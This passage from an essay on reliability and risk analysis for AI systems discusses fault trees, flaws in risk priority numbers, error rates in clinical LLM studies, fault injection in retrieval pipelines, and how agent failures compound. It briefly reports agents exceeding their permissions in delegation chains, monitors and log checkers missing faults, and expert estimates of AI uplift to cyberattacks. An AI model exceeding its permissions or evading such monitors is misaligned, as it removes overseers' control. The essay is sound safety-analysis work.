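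That is a reasonable choice for general advice to people who type medical questions into a chatbot, but it is a poor guide for a clinic that uses a note-writing tool, because the score reflects a task the tool doesn't perform. The rate for the clinic's task is more than thirty times lower, which a reader couldn't tell from the score of 8 alone.

Some of the other scores rest on evidence that is only weakly related to language models. Privacy gets the highest score, 9 for patients and 8 for clinicians. As evidence, the table cites breaches that exposed 133 million US health records in 2023, mostly through cloud services and suppliers' platforms. These breaches show how exposed health data are in general, but not how much a language model adds to the exposure. The table and the text also disagree on the patient score for loss of clinical skills. The table gives no score because the risk does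 not apply to patients, while the text gives a 2.

Equal weighting also hides whether a harm is common or severe. If it means averaging, a harm scored 9 for prevalence and 1 for severity gets a 5, the same as a harm with those scores reversed. Moëll and Sand Aronsson do say that their scores are ordinal and meant only for setting priorities.

### An oncologist's review of 78 flagged answers

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* and judged real errors one at a time. They gave language models the complete records of 183 patients who had had breast cancer treatment or screening, and asked 1,664 questions about the patients, such as which breast had the tumour or whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. An automatic grader marked 95.3% of the answers from the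 best model, Llama-3.1-70B, as right and the other 78 as wrong.

A breast cancer specialist then reviewed the 78 answers without seeing the reference answers. The specialist judged that 48 contained a clinically significant error, one that could influence diagnosis, treatment or other care. Another 15 contained an insignificant error, and 15 were correct after all. The rate of clinically significant errors was therefore 48 in 1,664, or 2.9%.

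The figure of 0.029 is more useful for a fault tree than any of the scores above because it has a clear unit of exposure (one question about one patient) and counts the errors that could matter to the patient. An analyst could use it as the probability of the basic event "the answer contains a clinically significant error" for this model on similar questions. If the answers were independent, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.04.

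The real rate could still be higher, because the specialist checked only the answers that the grader had flagged and some cases where the model gave different answers to two wordings of the same question. Nobody would have noticed a wrong answer that the grader passed and the model repeated under the other wording.

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also dropped 242 of the 1,927 questions, leaving 1,685. The same specialist had written the reference answers twice, two months apart, and the two versions disagreed on the dropped questions. Removing them gave a cleaner standard for grading, but a model might also be expected to struggle with ambiguous records. If the model had made significant errors on 10% of the dropped questions, its overall rate of significant errors would have been 3.8%. The prompt also listed the permitted answers, which a busy doctor would not normally do.

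In 16 cases, one of the two wordings produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. The model used no random sampling, so the change in wording caused the difference. But using the other wording would have corrected at most 16 of the 48 significant errors.

About three-quarters of the real errors in the Finnish study were clinically significant, compared with 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions in the consultation notes. The Finnish share is probably higher because the questions were all about facts that affect cancer care, whereas a consultation note contains many minor details. The share of serious errors therefore depends on the task, as does the error rate. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the later version of the emergency department study in the inventory, reports that individual errors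 had a low potential for harm on average, although a low average can include a few dangerous errors among many trivial ones.

### Why equal risk priority numbers can hide unequal risks

A team that multiplies its scores into an RPN can lose track of the risk even if every score is right. Suppose that a hospital uses 5-point scales for discharge summaries, with these invented meanings:

| Score | Occurrence: share of summaries with the error | Detection: share of errors that the doctor misses |
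|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 1% | 40% |
| 4 | 5% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 95% |

The team then scores two failure modes, both of which could kill a patient:

| Failure mode | O | S | D | RPN | Missed errors per 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary leaves out a severe allergy | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 7 |
| Summary lists a stopped blood thinner as current | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 100 |

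The RPNs and severity scores are equal, but the blood thinner error gets past the doctor 14 times as often. The last column is the product of the percentages behind the scores. For the blood thinner error, this is 5% × 20% = 1%, or 100 in 10,000. That product is a probability, like the product at an AND gate, but the product of the ranks, 4 × 2 = 8, is not. Dividing the RPN by its maximum of 125 doesn't give the probability either, since 40/125 = 0.32 is unrelated to the 1%.

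An RPN can even put failures in the wrong order. Suppose a third failure mode, a wrong insulin dose, scores 3 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 3 for detection. Its RPN of 45 is the highest of the three, so the team would deal with it first. But 1% × 40% gives 40 missed errors per 10,000 summaries, less than half the number for the blood thinner.

This happens because ordinal scores only put failures in order, so a team could just as well label the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The new labels wouldn't change how common any failure is or the order of the individual scores, but all three failure modes would now have an RPN of 256. Because the ranking depends on the choice of labels, it can't be a finding about the system.

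Multiplication also produces many ties. Three scores on 5-point scales can combine in 125 ways but have only 30 different products. An RPN of 12, for example, could come from scores of 1, 3 and 4 or of 2, 2 and 3, in any order.

### When ranks are good enough for ordering repairs

Defenders of RPNs can reply that a failure-mode table is a tool for deciding what to fix first. On this view, the scores only have to put the worst problems near the top, and nobody should read them as probabilities. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* describes the method as a way to prioritise action before an incident happens, while noting that it relies heavily on expert judgement. Moëll and Sand Aronsson make the same defence of their harm scores.

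The reply holds whenever one failure mode scores at least as high as another on all three scales and higher on at least one. If the scores are right, no relabelling can change which of the two comes first. The reply doesn't hold when one failure is more common and the other is harder to detect, as with the allergy and the blood thinner, because some relabelling would reverse their order. If a team's scores were spread evenly and independently over three 5-point scales, only about 42% of pairs of failure modes would have an order that no relabelling could change.

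The reply is also stronger when the exact order matters little. A team that plans to fix its ten worst problems loses nothing if the third and fourth are swapped. The same is true of a team that uses a cut-off to shorten a long list, as Nair and colleagues did with their threshold of 125, provided that nobody treats a score below the cut-off as proof that a failure is acceptable. An RPN cannot show that a system is safe enough to use, because that depends on how often patients would come to harm.

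A team can avoid multiplying scores by taking the highest one instead. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a chatbot safeguard that scores each answer for two kinds of hallucination on a five-level scale and keeps the higher score. This method uses only the order of the scores, so renumbering the shared scale in the same order would not change which answers rank worst. But an answer with one serious problem gets the same score as an answer with two. Small language models assign the scores in this system, so the scores can be wrong.

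If a team has counted anything, the simplest remedy is to write the count next to the score, as in "Occurrence 3 (4 of 400 summaries, 120 patients)". This takes up little more space in a table than "3". The team can still sort its list, and a later analyst could use the count in a fault tree.

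## Measuring failures in software pipelines and agents

A doctor can count the errors in a clinical note by checking it against the consultation, but finding where an error began is harder when software took several steps to produce the text. In a retrieval pipeline, a wrong answer may start with a badly worded search, and an agent may act on a mistake it made 30 steps earlier. A fault tree needs a failure probability for each step, but most test records show only whether the final result was right.

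### Failure-mode tables for agents

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, present a table they call an AI-FMEA, which lists 12 failure modes, such as hallucination, unsafe actions, tool failures and loss of information between agents. Each row gives typical causes, warning signs and controls. One row covers "zombie memory", where an agent keeps reusing outdated stored material. The warning sign is an unsupported claim that keeps coming back, and one control is to let stored items expire.

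Pan and colleagues collected causes from real incidents, including a Deloitte Australia report with a fabricated court quotation and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. They explain that news of an incident rarely includes the number of reports or chats in which nothing went wrong, so they use incidents only to classify causes, and their table has no scores or probabilities.

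They also describe a failure in which every component works as intended. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search found a matching document, and the model summarised it faithfully. A fault tree with one basic event per component would omit this failure unless the analyst added an event such as "the document store contains an outdated procedure".

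*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute in Australia published in 2025, names six failure modes of groups of agents. In one, agents reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. In another, they get stuck in conversational loops. The list doesn't include likelihoods. The institute leaves each organisation to judge severity, because it depends on what the organisation's agents do. It also describes ways for organisations to measure likelihood themselves, such as simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks.

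The counts in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* are counts of alerts. The system tested was an early version of an agent that checks financial documents for an audit. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, eight monitors raised 10,453 alerts. Each alert had a severity level adapted from a US military safety standard. Software sent the 243 "critical" alerts to people and logged the other 10,210 as "marginal".

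Neither group of alerts gives an occurrence rate. A single defect, which made the agent read every document as an invoice, caused 10,057 of them. One repair would remove nearly all of these, so the count reflects how many documents the defect affected. Of the 243 critical alerts, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had accidentally added to the document folders, and the other 23 concerned the agent. The method also includes ratings for probability and exposure, but the experiment used only severity because a test of one synthetic system could not supply the other two.

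### Scores and counts for 14 multi-agent failure modes

The blog post *Integrating the 14 Failure Modes of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Mohd. Asaad Abrar S., 2025) gives each failure mode an RPN based on 5-point scales. The post has not been peer reviewed and gives no method for choosing the scores.

The 14 failure modes come from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who did count. They studied traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did, from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They built the list from 150 traces, with very high agreement between human annotators (a kappa of 0.88). A language model then helped to label more than 1,600 traces. Half of the 14 modes are enough to compare the two sources:

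| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN in the post | Share of counted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 | 9.1% |
| Agent disobeys its role | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Conversation restarts | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 | 2.2% |
| Action does not match reasoning | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 13.2% |
| Agent fails to ask for clarification | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 6.8% |
| Agent ignores another agent's input | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 | 1.9% |
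| Agent stops too early | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 6.2% |

Actions that did not match the agent's reasoning were almost nine times as common as agents disobeying their role, yet the first failure mode has an occurrence score of 2 and the second has a score of 4. Swapping the scores would raise the first mode's risk priority number (RPN) from 50 to 100 and lower the second's from 60 to 30. The first would then rank above every other mode in the post, where the highest RPN is currently 80.

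The comparison is a little unfair to Abrar, who worked from an earlier edition of the study with about 200 traces. But the category that includes mismatched actions changed little between editions, from 36.9% of failures to 32.3%. Some of the post's scores also look reasonable, such as the 4 for step repetition, which is common. But a reader can't tell which scores are good without checking the counts, which make the scores unnecessary.

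The percentages in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* add up to about 100% over all 14 modes, so they are shares of the failures found, not probabilities per task. The systems in the study failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. If every failed task had exactly one failure mode, mismatched actions, which make up 13.2% of failures, would affect 5.4% of tasks in the best system (0.132 × 0.41) and 11.4% in the worst (0.132 × 0.867). This range also assumes that every system has the same mix of failures. The figures would be higher if some failed tasks had several failure modes.

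Other papers may repeat such percentages in a new setting. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how prevalent five of the table's modes were in its own agent's runs, and its figures match the table's to the decimal. Two separate counts are unlikely to agree so exactly, so it is safer to treat both as one set of numbers.

The same paper found that, with Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. An agent may have good reason to repeat a step while exploring a problem. Frequency alone therefore doesn't justify including step repetition in a fault tree as a cause of failure.

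A small sample of runs may miss rare failure modes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this on 3,211 failed runs with 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained about 81% of the labels, samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. The label for an agent misreading a tool's output was among the last to appear as samples grew. A team that builds its failure-mode table from 50 logs would miss about five of the 26 labels, although it would find all the broad categories they belong to.

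### Attributing wrong answers to the earliest error

One way to count failures by stage is to trace each wrong answer to the earliest stage that went wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. An analyst reads the logs and attributes 12 of the wrong answers to retrieval and the other 8 to generation, the step in which the model writes the answer.

Retrieval then accounts for 60% of the failures and generation for 40%. These shares help a team decide what to repair, but a fault tree needs the probability that each stage fails. For retrieval, the estimate is 12 in 100, or 12%. Generation can be tested fairly only when retrieval has worked, so its estimate is 8 in the remaining 88, or 9.1%. Combining the two estimates with the OR formula gives the correct total: 1 − 0.88 × 0.909 = 0.20.

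The generation failure rate of 8 in 88 is correct only if every retrieval failure produced a wrong answer. Suppose retrieval failed on 18 questions, but the model answered six of them correctly from its training. Those six would not appear in the logs of wrong answers. Retrieval's failure rate would be 18%, not 12%, and generation would have failed in 8 of 82 cases, or 9.8%.

Putting the corrected rates into the same OR gate would give 1 − 0.82 × 0.902 = 0.26, which is too high, because the tree treats every retrieval failure as a wrong answer. The analyst has to add the event "the answer is wrong after a retrieval failure", with probability 12/18, and join it to the retrieval failure with an AND gate. The total is then 0.18 × 0.667 + 0.82 × 0.098 = 0.20 again. To do this, she needs to check the retrieval logs of correct answers as well as wrong ones.

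In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) ran 300 questions from public datasets through each of five open-source pipelines, for a total of 1,500 runs. Two language models were given the reference answer and the evidence for it, and judged whether each stage had introduced a fault. A third model settled the 367 runs on which their verdicts differed.

| Stage | What it does | Faulty runs | Rate |
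|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Rewords the question for searching | 42 of 600 | 7.0% |
| Embedder | Converts the question into numbers for matching | 10 of 1,500 | 0.7% |
| Retriever | Fetches passages | 227 of 1,500 | 15.1% |
| Reranker | Selects the best passages | 62 of 900 | 6.9% |
| Generator | Writes the answer | 329 of 1,500 | 21.9% |

The denominators differ because some pipelines have no rewriter or reranker. Each rate is calculated over all runs that included the stage, so it is much closer to a basic-event probability than a share of failures is.

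At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, and 202 of those still ended with a correct answer. The condition behind the 8 in 88 therefore often fails in practice. In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the definition, but the model supplies it from its training. The same fault would matter if the question were about the company's own leave policy, which the model can't have learned in training.

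The generator's failure rate in the Naveed data also depends heavily on the method used to measure it. Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 had a fault in a stage before the generator, 97 had a fault only in the generator, and 8 had no fault that the judges could find. Earliest-error attribution would therefore count 97 generator failures in the remaining 1,248 runs, or 7.8%. The judges looked at every run and found generator faults in 21.9%.

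The two figures measure different events. The judges counted a fault if a correct answer included an extra unsupported claim, or if the generator should have said that its passages did not contain the answer. A figure close to 7.8% suits a fault tree whose top event is "the user receives a wrong answer", while 21.9% is a better starting point if the top event is "the user receives any unsupported statement".

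Naveed and colleagues say both that the 252 wrong answers had a faulty stage before the generator and that this stage caused them. The second claim is stronger, because a wrong answer can follow a retrieval fault and still have another cause. For instance, the model might have misread the right passage too. Developers of diagnostic tools for agents test for causes more directly with counterfactual replay, in which they correct one step, rerun the rest and see whether the task now succeeds. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), the developers of one such tool, AgenTracer, trained it on runs they had labelled partly in this way.

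Attribution also depends on who reads the logs. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave several language models the same final responses, reference answers and definitions of failure, and they still disagreed about the detailed causes. Naveed and colleagues compared their own log checker, RAGLog, with two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. None of the three saw the reference answers. From the published precision and recall, it is possible to work out what rate of generator faults each tool would have reported:

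| Who looked for generator faults | Implied rate |
|---|---|
| Judges with reference answers | 21.9% |
| RAGLog | about 23% |
| Claude Code | about 11% |
| Codex | about 7% |

The runs were identical, so the threefold spread comes entirely from how failures were detected. RAGLog's rate is close to the judges' partly by luck, because its false alarms roughly cancel out the faults it missed. A company that used Codex to check its logs could conclude that its generator failed only a third as often as the judges' rate indicates. The judges can also be wrong, since they are language models and nobody labelled all the runs by hand.

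The rates in the Naveed study are averages over five pipelines whose generators ranged from GPT-4.1 nano to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they don't describe any one product. Each question also appears five times, once per pipeline, so a hard question can fail five times.

Some stage-level figures look like failure rates but can't be used as such in a fault tree. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a pipeline that keeps searching until one of its parts decides it has enough evidence. A language model graded that decision as right in 54% of cases on trivia questions and 83% on one set of multi-step questions. The remaining 46% and 17% combine two errors with different effects. Stopping too early may leave the answer without its evidence, while an unnecessary extra search takes time and may bring in distracting text.

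### Injecting faults to see whether they spread

Some faults are too rare to study by waiting for them. The embedder in the Naveed study was faulty in only 10 of 1,500 runs, far too few to show what such a fault does to the answer. Engineers can instead cause the fault on purpose and observe how it affects the answer.

Naveed and colleagues placed a program between each pipeline and the outside services it calls. The program altered one message during a run, and every later stage then reacted to the altered message as it would to a real fault. The alterations included:

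- adding a wrong year to the reworded question
- misspelling the most important name in the query
- withholding the passages that contained the answer
- pushing those passages just below the cut-off for the generator
- surrounding them with passages about similar people or things.

The experiment used only questions that the pipeline had handled without fault. The judges, who did not know whether or where the pipeline had been altered, confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in 345 of 634 runs. In the other 289, the alteration had no effect that the judges counted as a fault. For instance, an altered reranker might rank the right passage lower but still pass it on.

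The 54% depends on which alterations the researchers chose, so it is not a general probability that an alteration causes a fault. Almost every alteration to the rewriter or embedder counted as a fault, because under the judges' rules a query with a misspelled name is faulty whatever happens next. Many alterations to later stages did not count as faults.

An injection experiment also does not show how often a fault occurs. In the final test set of 480 runs, the embedder was faulty in 159, or 33%, because the researchers had injected most of those faults. Its natural fault rate was 0.7%. An analyst needs both the natural rate of a fault and the probability that it leads to a wrong answer, which an injection experiment can measure. If an experiment showed that a quarter of garbled queries led to a wrong answer (an invented figure), this fault would contribute 0.0067 × 0.25, or about 17 wrong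 answers in 10,000 questions.

Injected faults may also do less harm than natural ones. Of the 551 natural runs with a faulty stage, 349 (63%) ended in a wrong answer. Of the 480 injected runs, 333 had a faulty stage and 133 ended in a wrong answer, so at most 40% of the faulty runs ended in a wrong answer. One likely reason is that the researchers injected faults only into questions the pipelines had already handled successfully, which were probably easier than average. Natural faults tend to occur on hard questions, where a later stage is less able to compensate for them.

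Fault injection can also test a safeguard, by showing how often a fault gets past it. The three log checkers faced both kinds of fault, and all of them did worse on the natural ones:

| Log checker | Injected faults missed | Natural faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 14% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 54% |
| Codex | 26% | 60% |

An analyst who used injected faults to estimate Codex's miss rate would enter 0.26 in the fault tree, but its miss rate for natural faults was more than twice as high. Naveed and colleagues suggest that injected faults, such as a wrong year or a query cut in half, may be easier to spot in a log than natural ones. Claude Code and Codex also ranked in opposite orders on injected and natural faults, so injected faults did not reliably show even which was better.

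*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* tested an audit agent on 100 sets of documents, each seeded with one error, such as a total that did not match its invoices. The agent reported nothing in any of them. If the sets were independent, its miss rate for such errors was at least 97%, at 95% confidence.

That number is precise but will soon be out of date. The agent missed the errors because of two faults in how its developers had connected its parts. It read every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received only one at a time. Once the developers fix these faults, the miss rate could be almost anything. The experiment was still worth doing, because without seeded errors a developer could have taken 100 clean reports as evidence that all 100 sets of documents were free of errors.

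### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, researchers change the whole system's operating conditions and measure how often it fails. They might reword the questions, add spelling mistakes, delay a tool's reply or change the format of a document. Unlike fault injection, which breaks a chosen stage, a perturbation is usually something the system should be able to handle.

Reliability engineers have long tested hardware by running parts hotter or faster than normal so that they fail sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three equivalents for AI: giving the system more tasks, making its inputs harder, and worsening its operating conditions, for example by making tools fail. They cite experiments by Tan and colleagues, who disrupted web traffic between agents and the services they used and found that reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as the model.

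Each question in the Finnish study of breast cancer records had two wordings, which amounted to a small perturbation test. In 16 cases, about 1% of the questions, one wording led to a correct answer and the other to a clinically significant error.

The 1% applies only to the two wordings the researchers wrote. A doctor in a hurry might type three words and an abbreviation, and the study doesn't show how the model would respond to that. A perturbation test gives the probability of failure under a particular disturbance. To convert that probability into a failure rate for ordinary use, an analyst also needs to know how often the disturbance occurs in practice.

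The overall failure rate is an average of the rates for each type of input, weighted by how often each type occurs. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of cleanly typed questions and 30% of questions with a spelling mistake, and one question in ten has a spelling mistake. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075, or 7.5%. Reporting the 30% test result as the overall rate would overstate it by a factor of four, and testing only clean questions would understate it by a third. The proportion of questions with a spelling mistake comes from logs of real use, not from laboratory tests.

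Adversarial tests are harder to convert in this way. Researchers search for the most harmful inputs, so the result shows how severe the damage can be. An attacker will also repeat whatever works, so the frequency of the disturbance depends on how the system responds.

### What happens over 50 steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a small chance of failure at each one adds up. If each step fails with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the task, then:

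P(task fails) = 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395

So about 39% of 50-step tasks would fail. At 10 steps the figure is 10%, and at 100 steps it is 63%.

The formula is an OR gate with 50 inputs. It assumes that every step has the same failure probability, that steps fail independently, and that no failure can be repaired. None of these assumptions holds for a typical agent, though people often quote the formula to show that long tasks are hopeless for agents. For instance, one misunderstanding at the start can spoil 20 later steps, so that 20 failures have a single cause.

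Repair makes the largest difference. An agent that calls a tool with the wrong file name usually gets an error message and tries again. If the system repairs a share r of its failures before they do any harm, the effective failure probability per step falls to 0.01 × (1 − r):

| Share of failures repaired | Effective failure chance per step | Tasks of 50 steps that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 39% |
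| 37% | 0.63% | 27% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5% |

In the Naveed study, 37% of faulty runs still produced a correct answer. The pipelines had at most five stages, so the figure only illustrates the size of the effect here. An agent has more chances than a pipeline both to notice a mistake and to build on it. Pan and colleagues also list endless retries as a separate failure, so an attempted repair can cause a new problem.

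An agent can rewrite a faulty draft, but it can't take back an email or restore a deleted file that had no copy. An analyst should therefore give irreversible errors their own branch in the fault tree. If one step in a thousand makes an irreversible error, about 5% of 50-step tasks will include at least one, however good the agent is at correcting its other mistakes.

Pan and colleagues summarise an experiment that shows why a single top event can mislead. Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies in which a central agent delegates work to others. In some of them, a longer chain of delegation led the agents to exceed their permissions more often, even where they completed more tasks. In those cases, a fault tree for "the task is not completed" would have shown an improvement, and the increase in violations would have appeared only in a second tree, for "an agent does something it has no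 permission to do".

Average task length is not enough to estimate an agent's failure rate. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 10 steps and half take 90, for a mean of 50. If each step has a 1% chance of causing the task to fail, 9.6% of the short tasks and 59.5% of the long ones fail, or 34.5% overall, compared with 39.5% if every task took 50 steps. More importantly, the overall rate describes neither group. A company that tested mostly short tasks would badly underestimate how often the long ones fail.

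Working backwards from a task failure rate to a per-step rate is just as risky. If an agent fails on 39.5% of 50-step tasks, the formula gives a failure rate of 1% per step. But the agent would also fail on 39.5% of tasks if that share were impossible for it and it never failed on the rest. Shorter tasks would help a great deal in the first case but might not help at all in the second.

Repeating each task can show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 90% of single attempts and its failures are random, it will succeed five times out of five on 59% of tasks (0.9^5). If it always fails on the same 10% of tasks and never on the others, the figure will be 90%. A user can learn to avoid tasks that always fail, but must check every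 result to catch random failures.

### From test runs to a safety argument

Developers can use such measurements in a written argument that a system is reliable enough for a stated purpose, which Pan and colleagues call a reliability case. It covers what the system should do and under which conditions, what counts as a failure, how the developers tested the system and monitor it, and what the evidence cannot support. Pan and colleagues also want developers to specify what would make the evidence out of date, such as a new model or a new set of documents.

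Pan and colleagues take their worked example from automated driving, where companies have to record exposure. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies testing cars in California reported 479 disengagements, in which a car left automated mode. The companies also reported the distance driven, so Pan and colleagues could calculate disengagements per mile. Ranking the companies by this rate gives a different order from ranking them by the number of disengagements. Few operators of agents publish a comparable measure of exposure, although they could log tasks, hours or tool calls.

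Even with good exposure data, the uncertainty is easy to understate. The usual method for counts assumes that events occur independently, but Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that assumption allows. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling slightly until Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, after which they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. An agent's failures may also cluster, for example on the day a supplier changes its data format.

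A car that takes spoken instructions combines most of these problems. Suppose that a passenger can say "pull over after the next junction", that speech recognition turns this into text, and that a language model turns the text into an instruction for the driving software. This example and its numbers are invented. The top event is "the car does not carry out a valid command in time", and an OR gate joins three basic events:

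- Speech recognition gets the words wrong.
- The language model refuses a command that it should accept.
- The correct instruction arrives too late.

The first event resembles those in a perception fault tree, because the system has misread its surroundings. In a refusal, the model may have interpreted the command correctly but still declined it, perhaps because it sounds dangerous. Refusing to overtake usually leaves the car in a safe state, but refusing to stop may not, so these two refusals need separate events with different consequences.

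The analyst must set a time limit before assigning a probability to failure by delay. A test log might show that 2% of instructions took longer than three seconds and 20% took longer than one. The right figure for the fault tree depends on the car's speed and the command. Three seconds hardly matter for a change of destination, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in that time.

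Suppose the developers try 30 commands and record one failure of each kind. Each basic event has an estimated probability of 1 in 30, or 3.3%, with a 95% range from about 0.1% to 17%. The top event has three failures in 30, so its estimated probability is 10%, with a range from about 2% to 27%. If the 30 commands came from only three passengers, the ranges would be wider, because speech recognition may fail repeatedly on the same voice.

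Such a trial is good for finding failure modes. Three kinds of failure in 30 attempts would give the developers plenty to fix and show that speech recognition and timing deserve as much attention as the language model. But 30 attempts are far too few to show that the car is safe. Even if all 30 commands had worked, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 0.1% at the same confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 consecutive commands without a failure, all under the conditions in which passengers would use the car.

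## Using expert judgement where failures have not been counted

Analysts cannot get every probability in a fault tree by counting failures. A developer may not have time to run 3,000 test commands, the failure may be too rare to appear in any practical test, or the system may not exist yet. The analyst can then ask experts for estimates. Doing this by a set procedure is called expert elicitation, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The estimates reflect what a few people believed about a failure, so readers need to know who those people were, what evidence they had and how much they disagreed.

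### From opinions to a probability

Suppose the analyst of the question-answering assistant needs the chance that the reviewer misses a wrong draft, and nobody has counted. She could follow the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. She defines the event precisely. "The reviewer misses the error" might become "a reviewer with two minutes per answer and the source passage on screen approves an answer that contradicts the passage".
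2. She gives all the experts the same evidence, such as sample drafts and counts from similar work.
3. Each expert, working alone, writes down a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. They also give reasons.
4. The experts read each other's figures and discuss them, to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree.
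5. Each expert revises their figures alone.
6. The analyst pools the revised figures with a formula.

The formula used to combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. If three experts put the reviewer's miss rate at 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 20% and the mean is 30%. If the draft is wrong on 6.88% of questions, the top-event probability is 0.014 using the median and 0.021 using the mean. The individual estimates give probabilities from 0.007 to 0.041.

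### The Cybench pilot

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles for testing language models. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to turn results on these puzzles into a probability for one step of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group tries to break into a large company, and the step is creating and installing malicious software. They asked experts how likely the group was to succeed at this step with a language model that could solve a given puzzle but none harder.

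Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government bodies. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. They also excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

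The experts all started from the same estimate, made by professional forecasters in another study, that the group had a 25% chance of success without a language model. Their answers implied a 30% to 35% chance with the models available at the time (such as GPT-4o and o1) and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The 30% to 35% range is now out of date because newer models solve harder puzzles.

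The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the averages of their final estimates for the first four of the five puzzles, calculated from the individual answers:

| Time of fastest human team | Number of experts | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 5 | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 5 | 58% | 33% | 48% |

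The 48% estimate for the fourth puzzle is an average of two incompatible views, and no expert gave a figure close to it. The three experts in Group A said 55% or 60%, and the two in Group B both said 33%. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average would have been lower if Group B had had three members and Group A two.

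Discussion within the groups widened the split between them. Beforehand, one expert in Group A had estimated 40% for the fourth puzzle, which was closer to one Group B estimate of 35% than to the 55% and 60% given by colleagues in Group A. After the discussion, that expert moved to 55%. Each group had become more united around its own argument without hearing the other's. But discussion also helped correct at least one probable misunderstanding, when an expert in Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%.

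The scenario left so much open that participants had to ask how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were and how long the criminals had. The answer to the last question sets the unit of exposure. A 25% chance of success within a week implies a much more capable group than a 25% chance within a year, so two experts who assumed different periods would give different estimates even if they held the same view of the model.

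### SaferAI's models of nine kinds of attack

SaferAI, the research organisation that ran the pilot, extended the approach from one step to whole attacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a powerful state stealing secrets. The others were data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

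Each model multiplies four factors:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, if 50 groups each made 20 attempts a year, succeeded 5% of the time and caused $200,000 of damage per success, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. The units are consistent because the formula includes how often each group tries, which the delegation-risk example of harmful code does not. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double, since 1.2^4 ≈ 2.07.

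Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success using a structure much like a fault tree. An AND gate joins the steps, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has reached it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 broad tactics. Within a step, an OR gate joins methods that an attacker can try together, and a CHOICE gate joins methods of which the attacker can try only one. If two independent methods work 30% and 40% of the time, an OR gate gives a 58% chance of success, while a CHOICE gate gives at most 40%.

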